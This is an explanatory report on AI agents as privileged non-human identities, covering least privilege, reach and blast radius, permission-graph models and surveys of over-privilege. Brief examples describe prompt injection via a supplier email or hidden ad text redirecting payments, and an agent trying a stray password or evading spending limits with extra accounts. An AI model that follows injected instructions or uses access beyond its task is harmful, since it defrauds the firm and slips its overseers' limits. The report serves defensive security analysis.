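# The scope of action of AI agents compared with human accounts, as a security concern

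## What are non-human identities, and what is meant by their scope of action?

A non-human identity is an account, key or similar record that software uses to access computer systems without a person operating it. Organisations have long used these identities to run backups and move data, and now also give them to AI agents. In these systems, a language model chooses actions at run time and carries them out through tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Some security writers argue that agents are the most consequential identities an organisation has, because they can do a great deal and nobody can fully predict what they will do.

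Much of this argument comes from companies that sell security products. The start-up Token Security predicted that agents would become the most privileged and riskiest identities inside large organisations during 2026, according to SecurityBrief's *AI agents to outnumber humans, warns Token Security* (2025). Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents* describes them as a new form of privileged identity, "human-like in capability" but working at the volume and speed of machines. SANS, a security training organisation, says that older non-human identities follow fixed logic, while agents interpret instructions and can take unpredictable actions, as ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reported. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues instead that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

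### Identity, credential and permission

A clerk in a firm's accounts department wants to approve a supplier's invoice. Her identity is the record of her in the firm's directory, which holds her name, department and account number. She types a password and confirms a prompt on her phone. These are her credentials, which are used to prove her identity. The invoice system checks them against the record, which is called authentication. It then checks whether her identity is allowed to approve this invoice, which is called authorisation. This depends on a permission, a rule that lets an identity perform an operation on a resource. For example, a permission might let accounts clerks approve invoices up to £5,000. If the invoice is for £8,000, the system authenticates the clerk but doesn't authorise her to approve it.

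Software goes through the same steps. Every night, a program at the same firm collects the approved invoices and sends payment orders to the bank. It has its own identity and presents a key where the clerk presented a password, and the bank's system looks up what that identity may do. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping authentication and authorisation separate because they fail differently. An agent may hold a valid token even though nobody has authorised the particular action it is about to take.

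People also confuse identities with credentials. A credential is proof of an identity, and an organisation can replace or expire it without changing the identity itself, as NHIMG, an industry group for the management of non-human identities, explains. When the clerk changes her password, her permissions stay the same. A thief who copies the payment program's key can do anything the program is permitted to do. Software also tends to have more credentials to lose. Microsoft notes that a person typically has a single identity that gives access to a broad range of resources, whereas one program may hold several credentials for different resources.

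Official definitions of identity were written mainly with people in mind. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the 2025 digital identity guidelines from the US standards institute, defines a digital identity as the attributes that uniquely describe a subject in a given context, and limits "subject" to natural persons. One definition under NIST's *identity* entry refers to an individual's physical and behavioural characteristics, and only a note at the end extends it to software. NIST's term *non-person entity (NPE)* is close to what the industry now calls a non-human identity, and covers organisations and hardware as well as programs.

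Computer scientists were already using a more neutral term, "principal", half a century ago. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore "the unit of accountability". A principal, under this definition, does not have to be human. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses the same term when it advises developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

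### The kinds of identity in an organisation

The table sets out the usual arrangements. Practice varies a good deal between firms.

| Identity | Who creates it | What it presents | What chooses its actions | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The IT department, when the person joins | Password, phone code or passkey | The person | The person leaves and IT closes the account |
| Human administrator | The IT department, for selected staff | The same, often with stricter checks | The person | The person changes role or leaves |
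| Service account | An administrator or developer | Password, key or certificate | Fixed code | Someone retires it, often with no date in view |
| API key | A developer, through a service's settings | The key itself, a long secret string | Whatever program holds the key | It expires or someone revokes it |
| Application token | A service, after a user or administrator consents | The token itself | The application's code | It expires or someone withdraws consent |
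| Workload identity | A developer, or the platform that runs the program | Short-lived certificate or signed token | Usually fixed code | Often together with the running process |
| AI agent | A developer, an ordinary user or another program | Token or certificate; sometimes a shared key or a person's login | A language model, at run time | After minutes, or when a responsible person retires it |

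Some of the table's rows don't fit neatly. API keys and application tokens are strictly credentials, but NHIMG also lists API keys as non-human identities, because a service that receives a key often has no other way to identify the caller and so treats whoever holds the key as the identity. "Workload identity" is even harder to classify. Microsoft uses the term for the identity of any application, service, script or container, and acknowledges that the terminology is inconsistent across the industry. The table uses a narrower sense, the identity of one running process.

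The fourth column distinguishes the agent. A service account and an agent may hold the same permissions and present the same kind of certificate, but a developer specified the service account's actions in advance, while a model chooses the agent's actions while the agent is running.

Organisations also create and delete agents faster than the software that application accounts were built for. They expect an ordinary application to last and to have a known owner, but according to Microsoft, an agent might exist for minutes, and an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Microsoft's directory service, Entra ID, therefore has a separate type of account for agents. An agent with this type of account can use its own rights, or act on behalf of a user with rights that the user has passed to it. Where an older system accepts only human users, the agent can have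 a second account that looks like a person's but is labelled as an agent's. A human "sponsor" is responsible for the agent's lifecycle and access.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and others let them use a person's credentials. An agent that logs in with an accounts clerk's credentials appears in the records as that clerk. *The Agent Smith Dilemma* (Au, 2026) describes every deployed agent as a new "proxy identity" inside the organisation's perimeter. This is a fair description of the role, although agents that use shared keys or a person's credentials have no identity of their own.

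### Four levels of identity in one agent

Even an agent with its own account has more than one identity, and which one matters depends on the purpose of the check. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity. For example, the firm might use an agent that reads suppliers' emails, matches them with orders and prepares payments.

At the model level, an AI agent's identity is its trained model, meaning the weights, the architecture and the training data. This identity stays the same until someone retrains the model, and agents at different firms share it if they use the same weights. The closest thing to an identity document is the model card, a description published by the developer, but it cannot be used to verify which model is running.

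The agent level is the configuration, which consists of the standing instructions in the system prompt, the tools, and the credentials the firm has assigned. It may last for only a session or a task. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level, because all of these parts can change while the underlying model stays the same.

At the workload level, each running copy of a program on a machine has its own identity. It usually proves that identity with a short-lived certificate, such as one issued under SPIFFE, a framework for issuing identities to running programs. A thousand copies of the invoice agent would share one configuration, but each would have its own workload identity.

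The delegated level covers what the agent may do on someone else's behalf. The agent proves this authority with a token that traces it back to the clerk or the firm and lasts as long as the grant does. Each further handover should narrow the authority, a rule known as attenuation. Otsuka and colleagues admit that this level is not quite parallel to the other levels, because a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a delegated grant.

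This separation is useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account, and the agent follows it. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The model's weights have not changed, and the token still traces back to the clerk. The workload certificate is also valid, but it "authenticates the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it. All of these checks pass, yet the money goes to the wrong account because of what the running agent has read.

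Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies instead tell organisations to handle agents within their established security frameworks. The email example gives some support to Otsuka and colleagues' diagnosis but less to their remedy, because a conventional permission limiting changes to suppliers' bank details would have stopped the payment.

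### Permissions, reach, scope of action and blast radius

People who call an agent's access "broad" could mean any of four things. Permissions are the rules an administrator has set for the identity. Reach is all the resources the identity can get to, directly or through other credentials, accounts and systems it can use. Scope of action is all the operations it can perform on those resources. Blast radius is the harm that can follow if an attacker takes over the identity or if it misbehaves.

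An account's scope of action can be wider than its permissions suggest. Suppose a firm has a reporting program whose account has one permission, to read files in the finance department's shared folder. The account looks harmless on a list, but one of those files is an old settings file containing the password of the payments database's administrator, and the database accepts that password from anywhere on the firm's network.

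The account still has permission only to read one folder, but its reach includes that folder, the payments database and anything that the database administrator's account opens in turn. Its scope of action includes changing and deleting payment records, even though it is nominally read-only. The blast radius is the resulting damage: diverted payments, leaked bank details and perhaps a week in which the firm cannot pay anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a domain as the set of objects that a principal can currently access directly, so the database is outside the reporting account's domain even though it is within its reach. Working out reach means following such links from one credential to the next.

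Each of the four can move while others stay put:

- If the firm changes the password and deletes the old file, the account's permission is the same as before, but its reach shrinks to the folder.
- If the firm leaves the password where it is and cuts the database account down to reading, the database stays within reach and the scope of action loses the power to change or delete.
- Backups that the database administrator cannot touch leave permissions, reach and scope of action alone, and reduce the blast radius, because the firm can restore what it loses.
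- Ten thousand lunch menus added to the folder would increase the account's reach enormously and its blast radius hardly at all.

Counting resources is a poor way to measure danger, as the lunch menus show, and so is reading a list of permissions, as the password shows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that the privileges assigned to agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". This is true if privileges include all the access an agent can gain while it works, but misleading if they mean only the permissions on the agent's own account.

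An identity's scope of action is everything it can do, however unlikely. The reporting program has read that settings file every night for years without incident, because its code adds up columns and has no step for trying passwords. A thief with the program's key could try the password. An agent on the same account falls somewhere in between. If asked to find out why a payment is missing, it might read the file, notice the password and try it, with no thief involved. The account and its links therefore determine how broad the scope is, while unpredictability depends on what chooses the actions. The claim about agents involves both breadth and unpredictability, and each needs separate evidence.

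### Least privilege

The standard remedy for excessive access, least privilege, also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. Their 1975 paper states the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Holding or using more than that is over-privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two everyday examples of over-privileged agents: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

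The principle limits damage from accidents and errors as well as from attacks, according to the *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*, a guide for programmers, because a permission check takes no account of why a request was made. If the payment program has no permission to delete invoices, a thief who has its key cannot delete them through that account. Neither can the program itself after a programmer types the wrong folder name, nor an agent on that account that reads "clear the old invoices" as an order to erase them. The guide adds that when fewer programs hold privileges, fewer of them can interact in ways that nobody intended.

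"Necessary to complete the job" can also apply to time. The payment program runs for perhaps ten minutes a night, but its key gives access to the bank's system all day. Permission that stays in force whether or not a task is under way is called standing access, and a strict reading of the principle would remove it between runs. The principle also has to apply to reach. The reporting account would pass an audit of its permissions because it needs to read the finance folder, but the payments database would still be within its reach.

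This assumes that someone knows what the job requires. A developer can list every operation in the payment program from its code, but no such list exists for an agent before it runs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In the meantime, whoever sets up an agent has to guess what access it will need. Too little access leaves the agent stuck partway through its task, which people notice at once, but excess access may go unnoticed for years.

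## How is the reach of an account worked out?

A security team can work out an account's reach by drawing the organisation's systems as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is an identity, a credential or a resource. An arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can use or read the second. The account's reach is every node the team can get to by following arrows from the account.

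For the reporting program described earlier, the arrows run from its account through the finance folder and the old settings file to the payments database.

### Following the arrows

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the nodes. Account directories and cloud settings supply most of them, but the team has to search files, wiki pages and chat messages for stray copies of credentials.
2. Draw the edges. A permission gives an edge from an identity to a resource. A stored password gives an edge from the resource that holds it to the password, and another from the password to the identity it unlocks.
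3. Start at the account and mark every node one edge away. Then mark the neighbours of each newly marked node, skip any that already have a mark, and stop when a round adds nothing new. The marked nodes are the account's reach.
4. Beside each marked resource, write the operations that the account could perform on it. This gives the scope of action.
5. Give each resource a number for the harm its misuse would cause, and add up the numbers. The total is a worst-case estimate of the blast radius.

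Step three always finishes, because the graph is finite and the team marks each node at most once. Errors mostly come from the first two steps. If the team leaves out an edge, it also misses everything that can be reached only through that edge, and a forgotten key is an edge that nobody has listed.

Edges copied from a product's settings can also be wrong. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) worked out which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, could be brought about by each of three coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a planning mode that blocks its usual file-editing tool. In that mode it could bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its building mode, because it could still run shell commands, which can also edit files. Google's Gemini CLI has a planning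 mode that removes the shell as well, which left only 76 outcomes.

A plain arrow also cannot show that an action needs two parties. In the mode that asks the user for approval, OpenAI's Codex can bring about 318 of the outcomes alone and another 279 if the user agrees. In full-access mode, it can bring about all 599 alone. A graph with an arrow for every possible outcome would make the two modes look almost identical, with 597 outcomes in one and 599 in the other. Chen and colleagues therefore record the smallest groups of people and programs that can bring about each outcome. They consider what is possible, not how often it happens, so a user who approves every request without reading it still counts as a second party.

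### Worst-case and expected harm

In this invented example, a company has a support clerk, an AI agent that does similar work, and a script that runs every night. The clerk and the agent hold the same four permissions, for support tickets (misuse would cause harm of 1), the customer table (20), refunds (10) and an internal wiki (0). The script holds only the permissions for tickets and refunds. Years ago, someone pasted a key to the production database into a wiki page and forgot about it. Misuse of that database would cause harm of 100.

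| | Clerk | Agent | Nightly script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 31 | 31 | 11 |
| Worst case, including the database | 131 | 131 | 11 |
| Chance of following the path to the key | 0.01 | 0.2 | No path |
| Expected harm per failure | 32 | 51 | 11 |

An identity's direct harm is the total for the resources it has permission to use. The worst case also includes resources that can be reached by following the arrows further. For the clerk and the agent, this adds 100 for the database behind the wiki. The script has no arrow to the wiki, so its worst case equals its direct harm.

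Here, a failure means that the identity misuses its access, either by mistake or because someone has tricked it. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that each failure does all of the direct harm. If the clerk would follow the path to the key in one failure out of a hundred, the expected harm per failure is 31 + 0.01 × 100 = 32. If the agent would follow it in one out of five, the expected harm is 31 + 0.2 × 100 = 51.

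The worst case therefore depends only on permissions and what can be reached through them, so it is the same for an agent and a clerk with the same access. Expected harm also depends on behaviour. Deleting the key from the wiki lowers the expected harm from the clerk by 1 and from the agent by 20, so a company has more reason to look for forgotten keys once an agent can read its wiki.

Which figure matters more depends on the threat. If a thief takes over the clerk's account, the clerk's caution no longer protects anything. The thief will probably look for keys, so the expected harm rises towards 131. Expected harm per failure also leaves out how often failures happen. If the clerk failed ten times a year and the agent five times, the expected yearly harm would be 320 for the clerk and 255 for the agent, making the clerk the greater risk.

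In *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, Taipale and Lainio (2026) express this calculation mathematically for the credentials that services use. Each service v has a weight w(v) for the harm that compromising it would cause. The blast radius of a credential x is the sum of w(v) over every service that someone could reach from x. They multiply the blast radius by p(x), the chance that someone compromises x within a chosen period, and add up the results for all credentials.

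That total can be too high, because it counts a service once for each credential that leads to it. Suppose a database with a weight of 100 can be reached with either of two credentials, and each has a 0.5 chance of being compromised. The total is 50 + 50 = 100. But if the two events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 0.75, so the true expected harm is 75. If each chance is 0.01, the error is much smaller: the total is 2 and the true figure is 1.99. Taipale and Lainio use the simpler sum to search for good designs because it never understates the expected harm, however the events are related. They then calculate the exact figure where they have enough information.

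A simulation based on recorded traffic between services divided the services into up to six groups, each with its own root credential. This cut the average expected harm by up to 36% compared with a single group, although the risk figures were artificial.

Their probabilities describe a different event from the 0.01 and 0.2 in the example. Once someone compromises a credential, the model treats everything below it as compromised too. A clerk and an agent with the same credentials and chance of compromise would therefore get the same score. Scoring them differently would require a probability on the edge between the wiki and the key.

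### When permissions can change

In a working system, people and programs keep adding arrows while the team follows them, for example when an owner shares a folder, an administrator creates an account, or a program issues a key. The team may then want to know whether any sequence of allowed changes could give an identity a right it lacks today. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, called this the safety question and proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

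Their model keeps permissions in a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights to the object. The system also has a fixed set of commands for changing the table. A command checks that certain rights are present and can then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects or objects. In one of their examples, a command lets the owner of a file give another subject the right to read it. A right "leaks" when a command puts it in a cell that did not already contain it. Leaks can be harmless, since all sharing involves them.

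The proof shows that a permission system of this kind can imitate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a subject, and the symbol in the cell by a right that the subject holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state, and each subject owns the next one along, which keeps the cells in order. Each command carries out one step of the machine, creating a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A chosen right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can answer the safety question for every permission system.

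The result assumes that a system may have any commands of this form and may create new subjects without limit. The question is decidable if the system cannot create anything, but answering it can still take impractically long. It is also decidable if each command makes only one change, but this is too restrictive for real systems, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

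Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a mistake in the analysis of this one-change case. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that, when looking for leaks, they could ignore commands that delete rights. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and showed that several other versions of the safety question are also undecidable, so the main result stands.

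The theorem rules out a tool that takes any set of sharing rules and always determines correctly what they could eventually allow. Harrison and colleagues point out that someone may still be able to prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm that works for a whole class of systems. A company can also always follow the arrows that exist today.

They also explain that the safety question is useful only if the team first removes trusted subjects from the table. A file's owner can always give access away, so an analysis that includes her will always find a leak. A company might remove its database administrator for this reason. If an agent has the same rights, the company has to decide whether it trusts the agent enough to remove it as well. Even a worst-case analysis can therefore depend on a judgement about behaviour.

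### A model with an answer

Another approach is to fix the rules for changing permissions and study only those. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a model that researchers developed in response to the undecidability result. It represents permissions as a graph whose arrows carry labels for rights such as reading and writing. Two special rights, "take" and "grant", control how the others spread. There are four rules:

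- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- Create: x can make a new node and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it has over another node.

The forgotten key fits this model well. The agent has the take right over the wiki page because it can copy the page's contents. The page carries a right to use the database, so the agent can take that right.

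Because the rules never change, researchers could work out which patterns of arrows allow a right to spread. An algorithm can look for these patterns in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the create rule can add new nodes without limit. According to the textbook *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in 1976, the same year as the undecidability result.

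Snyder distinguishes between sharing a right and stealing it. To test whether a right can be shared, Snyder assumes that everyone cooperates. A right can be stolen if someone can get it without any of its original holders granting it, although the holders may help in other ways, perhaps because someone has duped them. Snyder also calculates how many subjects have to take part. In the wiki example the number is one, because the agent needs no help.

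The model is fast because it leaves out detail. Someone with the grant right over another node can pass on any right they hold, and the model has no way to restrict which ones. Real access systems routinely set such restrictions, so a company that simplifies its rules to fit the model will get a quick answer that may include paths its real rules would block.

### Measures proposed for agents

Recent work on agents measures reach in several ways. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agent security, uses the term "impact scope". One definition it takes from earlier work is the set of all resources that a subject can access in a permission graph, which is the same as reach. The review rates each action on its impact scope, how confidential the data is, and how hard the action would be to undo. The action's risk is the highest of these three ratings.

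This risk score deliberately ignores likelihood. A separate trust score covers the reliability of the information and tools behind the agent's plan, and the system allows an action only if trust divided by risk is above a threshold. In one example, an agent reads hidden text in a web advertisement that tells it to transfer money. The review gives the agent's information a trust score of 0.09 and its intention a score of 0.3, which multiply to 0.027. The transfer has the maximum risk of 1, so the ratio is also 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5, and the system stops to ask the user. However, if trust scores cannot go above 1, a transfer with this risk rating would fall below the threshold even if the user had asked for it. The example therefore doesn't show that the trust score can separate good requests from bad ones.

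Impact scope is defined as a set of resources, so it also leaves out how much each resource matters. Taking the highest of three ratings loses information too, because an action that affects many systems gets the same score whether or not anyone can undo it.

Shi and colleagues also make an undecidability argument. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate a Turing machine and delete the system's root directory only if the machine stops. No algorithm can determine in advance, for every such agent, whether it will stay within its permissions. This result concerns what an agent will do, whereas the 1976 theorem concerns which rights can spread. It also applies to ordinary programs, so it doesn't by itself make agents a special case. A developer can still read one short nightly script and see what it does, and a system that blocks the deletion doesn't need to predict whether the agent will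 attempt it.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, measures how far apart an agent's powers lie within an organisation. The theory arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root and divisions, departments and teams on the levels below. The radius between two actions is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the root as 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. For two actions on the same resource, the radius is zero.

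In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to an operations division at depth 1. A financial rate feed and an engineering signing key are both highly sensitive, with F at 1.75, so the radius between them is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Audit evidence in operations and a legal record in the corporate division share only the root, so the radius between them is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88. An agent that can act on both the audit evidence and the legal record exceeds the example's limit of 0.5.

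The theory then extends the measure to groups of agents. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. This influence counts only when the radius between their actions reaches a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

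For example, one agent can write to the rate feed and to a queue, both within finance, so its own radius is only about 0.05. A second agent reads the queue and can also read the signing key. When Parisel includes the second agent's actions, the first agent's radius rises to about 0.22. Reviewing only the first agent's permissions would not reveal this increase. The higher figure is a deliberate overestimate, since writing to a queue does not necessarily let one agent control another. But it is a sensible precaution, because an agent may treat text from another agent as an instruction.

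The radius doesn't account for the type of operation, so an agent that can read and delete the same database has a radius of zero, as does an agent whose only permission is to delete it. Parisel leaves such cases to ordinary permission checks and other parts of the theory. The theory also doesn't cover the order and timing of actions, the loss of a service, or financial loss. Because it doesn't account for how likely an agent is to use its powers, the clerk and the agent in the earlier example would have the same radius if the company analysed both.

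Another recent measure, in *Bounded Agents* (2026), sets a ceiling on blast radius that cannot rise as agents delegate work to one another.

### Resources acquired while running

An agent can also change the graph while it works, by renting a server, opening an account, obtaining a key or starting another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to acquire a resource does not determine what that resource will be able to do once the agent has it.

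Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The purchase passes every check, including price, payment and delivery. But the server comes with an administrator's credential and can make changes outside the company's network, so the agent's reach is much wider than anyone intended.

Spending limits aren't enough to limit an agent's reach. An agent allowed only one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. A refund can also restore the agent's budget even though the credential it bought still works. Cloud providers already deal with parts of this problem. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, has separate permissions for starting a server and for giving that server a role.

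Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource. An intermediary program called a broker receives the resource and keeps its credentials away from the agent. The broker uses the provider's records to work out what the resource can actually do, then considers it alongside everything else the agent has, because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a company might let an agent read sensitive data or publish material outside the company, but not both. If the combination is acceptable, the broker gives the agent a restricted way to use the resource and checks each later use.

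In tests, the design accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers specified these cases beforehand, so the tests show that the rules work as intended, but not how often real providers grant more access than a customer asked for.

The design also works only if every new resource passes through the broker and the provider's records are accurate enough to establish what the resource can do. A key that an agent finds on a wiki page would not pass through the broker, so the company would still have to find that key itself. Zhu and Wang limit the design to types of resource for which the checks are decidable, citing the 1976 theorem as their reason for not attempting the general case.

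## Do non-human identities hold more access than people do?

Non-human identities far outnumber people in most published counts, but these counts don't measure how much access each identity holds or how much of that access it uses. Companies that sell security products often present the ratio as a sign that software has too much access. The evidence that each non-human identity holds more access than a person is weaker, because the few comparisons are either close or ambiguous. Both people and software leave most of their permissions unused.

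### Counting identities

CyberArk, an identity security company, reports 82 machine identities for each human in *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025). This ratio comes from a survey of 2,600 cybersecurity decision makers, which the market researchers Vanson Bourne conducted for CyberArk. Otsuka and colleagues cite a ratio of 144 to 1 from Entro, another security company, which used records from its own customers. Entro's researchers analysed more than 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025, according to Cabra (2025) in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*.

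Palo Alto Networks has since bought CyberArk. Its *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a new survey by the same researchers, puts the ratio of non-human to human identities at 109 to 1. Older counts are much lower. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) put the ratio at ten to one in cloud systems, double Microsoft's 2021 figure. The security company Varonis found that only one in four of the cloud identities it analysed was non-human, according to BetaNews' *43 percent of cloud identities are abandoned and unused* (2021).

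| Source | Non-human identities per human | Included in the count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varonis, in BetaNews | 0.3 | APIs, serverless applications, virtual machines and similar | 200,000 cloud identities |
| Microsoft | 10 | Virtual machines, apps, services, containers and scripts | Over 500 risk assessments |
| CyberArk | 82 | Machine identities | Survey of 2,600 people |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 | Service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities and AI agents | Survey of 2,930 people |
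| Entro, in Cabra | 144 | Non-human identities at Entro's customers | 27 million identities |

Some of the spread probably reflects growth, but a lot depends on what each count includes. Suppose a firm has one employee, with an ordinary account and an administrator's account, and one program, with a service account, two API keys and a certificate, running as six copies. If the firm counts only accounts, it has one non-human identity and two human ones. If it counts the employee once, and counts the service account and every key, certificate and running copy, the ratio is ten to one. A report covered in BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge* gives a ratio of 17 non-human identities to each human worker.

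Averages can also mislead. If nine firms have a ratio of 10 to 1 and a tenth has 1,000 to 1, the average is 109 to 1, which is far from the ratio at any of the ten firms.

The ratios are hard to compare even within a single series. Palo Alto Networks reported 109 machine identities per person, made up of 79 AI agents and 30 of other kinds. A year earlier, CyberArk reported 82 machine identities per person in total. Unless most of those 82 were already agents, the number of non-agent machine identities per person must have fallen sharply, yet respondents in 2026 named machine identities as a leading cause of growth. It seems more likely that respondents had started to classify existing software as agents, or that many were guessing.

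Entro's figures have a similar problem. Its ratio of non-human to human identities rose 56% in a year, from 92:1 to 144:1, according to SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1*, while Cabra puts the growth in non-human identities at 44%. Both can be true only if the number of human identities fell about 8%, or if Entro studied a different group of customers.

Even an accurate ratio of non-human to human identities doesn't measure how much access each identity has. If a firm replaces one account that has ten permissions with ten accounts that have one each, it has ten identities instead of one, but a thief who steals one key gets a tenth of the permissions. Applying least privilege can therefore raise the ratio. If the firm instead runs ten agents on one shared account, it has fewer identities, but that account has more access.

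### What security leaders report

The most direct comparison between AI systems and people comes from Teleport, which sells identity software for computing infrastructure. Teleport (2026) commissioned Eleven Market Research to survey 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Seventy per cent said AI systems had more access than a human in the same role. In *2026 Research*, Pitts (2026) reports that 51% of respondents answered "slightly" and 19% "significantly".

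The survey covered much more than agents. Its definition of AI in infrastructure included machine-to-machine communication, compliance automation and incident detection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. An incident detection tool may need to read logs from every system in the company, which few employees would need to do, so it can have more access than a person without having more than its task requires.

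Teleport also found an AI-related incident rate of 76% among organisations with over-privileged AI systems, against 17% among those that gave AI only the privileges it needed for its task. Pitts concludes that least privilege can reduce incident rates by a factor of up to 4.5, but the survey can't establish that.

Many of these incidents may not have involved AI. Only 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident, and another 24% suspected one. The published rates evidently include suspected incidents, because the rate was 67% for organisations that relied heavily on static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived keys, and 47% for those that relied on them little, both above 35%. The least-privilege group, which had the 17% rate, is also small. If it and the over-privileged group make up the whole sample, the overall rate of 59% implies that about 146 organisations were over-privileged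 and nearly 60 were not, so the 17% would represent about ten organisations.

How heavily a company uses AI could also explain the association, since heavy users will probably give AI more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong. There is slight evidence of this in the survey, where organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Confidence is unlikely to cause incidents by itself, but Pitts suggests that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex agents without securing them properly. The same could be true of organisations that grant wide access.

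Cause and effect may also run the other way. A company that investigates an incident may discover that its AI system had too many permissions. A company that has had no incident may never have looked, and may sincerely report that it follows least privilege. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, if companies tighten access after an incident and then report that they follow least privilege.

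Least privilege very plausibly prevents some incidents, but the survey is weak evidence of how many, and Teleport has a commercial interest in showing a large effect.

Palo Alto Networks' survey shows a smaller gap between human and non-human access, although that company also sells identity products. Respondents estimated that 40% of AI agents, 40% of machine identities and 42% of their human workforce had access to organisational data, such as financial records or customers' personal details. These estimates suggest that an agent is about as likely as an employee to have some access to such data, but they don't show how much access each has. An agent that can read one customer list counts the same as an employee who can delete the whole customer database. In the same survey, 96% of respondents said that people in their organisation had access far beyond what their roles required.

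### Permissions granted and permissions used

Records from working systems are better evidence than surveys because they don't rely on memory or guesswork. A monitoring tool compares the permissions each identity holds with a log of that identity's actions. Microsoft's *View and download the Permissions analytics report* counts permissions that an identity holds directly, inherits from a group or gets by assuming a role. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Cloud Identity Security functionality* treats a permission as unused if it was last used at least 90 days ago.

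Almost all identities hold far more permissions than they use. Microsoft found that identities used 1% of the permissions they held. For example, an administrator who held all of the more than 40,000 permissions available across the main cloud platforms and used 400 would be using about 1%. The security company Permiso put usage at 5.3% across all users and roles in its summary of 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* (2023).

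The percentage of permissions that go unused is only a rough guide to over-privilege. A program that prepares the annual accounts may do nothing for eleven months and still need its access. The percentage also gives every permission equal weight, whether it lets an identity list folder names or delete a database. And a count of permissions leaves out whatever an identity could reach through a forgotten key.

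Microsoft's report doesn't settle whether people or machines hold more unused access, because it says that workload identities use less than 5% of their permissions but gives no matching figure for people. Its other figures are hard to reconcile. More than half of all identities are "super admins", which have access to all permissions and all resources, and more than 40% of super admins are workloads. But if there are ten workloads for every person, people make up only about 9% of identities, so at least four-fifths of super admins must be workloads. Either "more than 40%" greatly understates the workloads' share or the figures describe different groups of identities.

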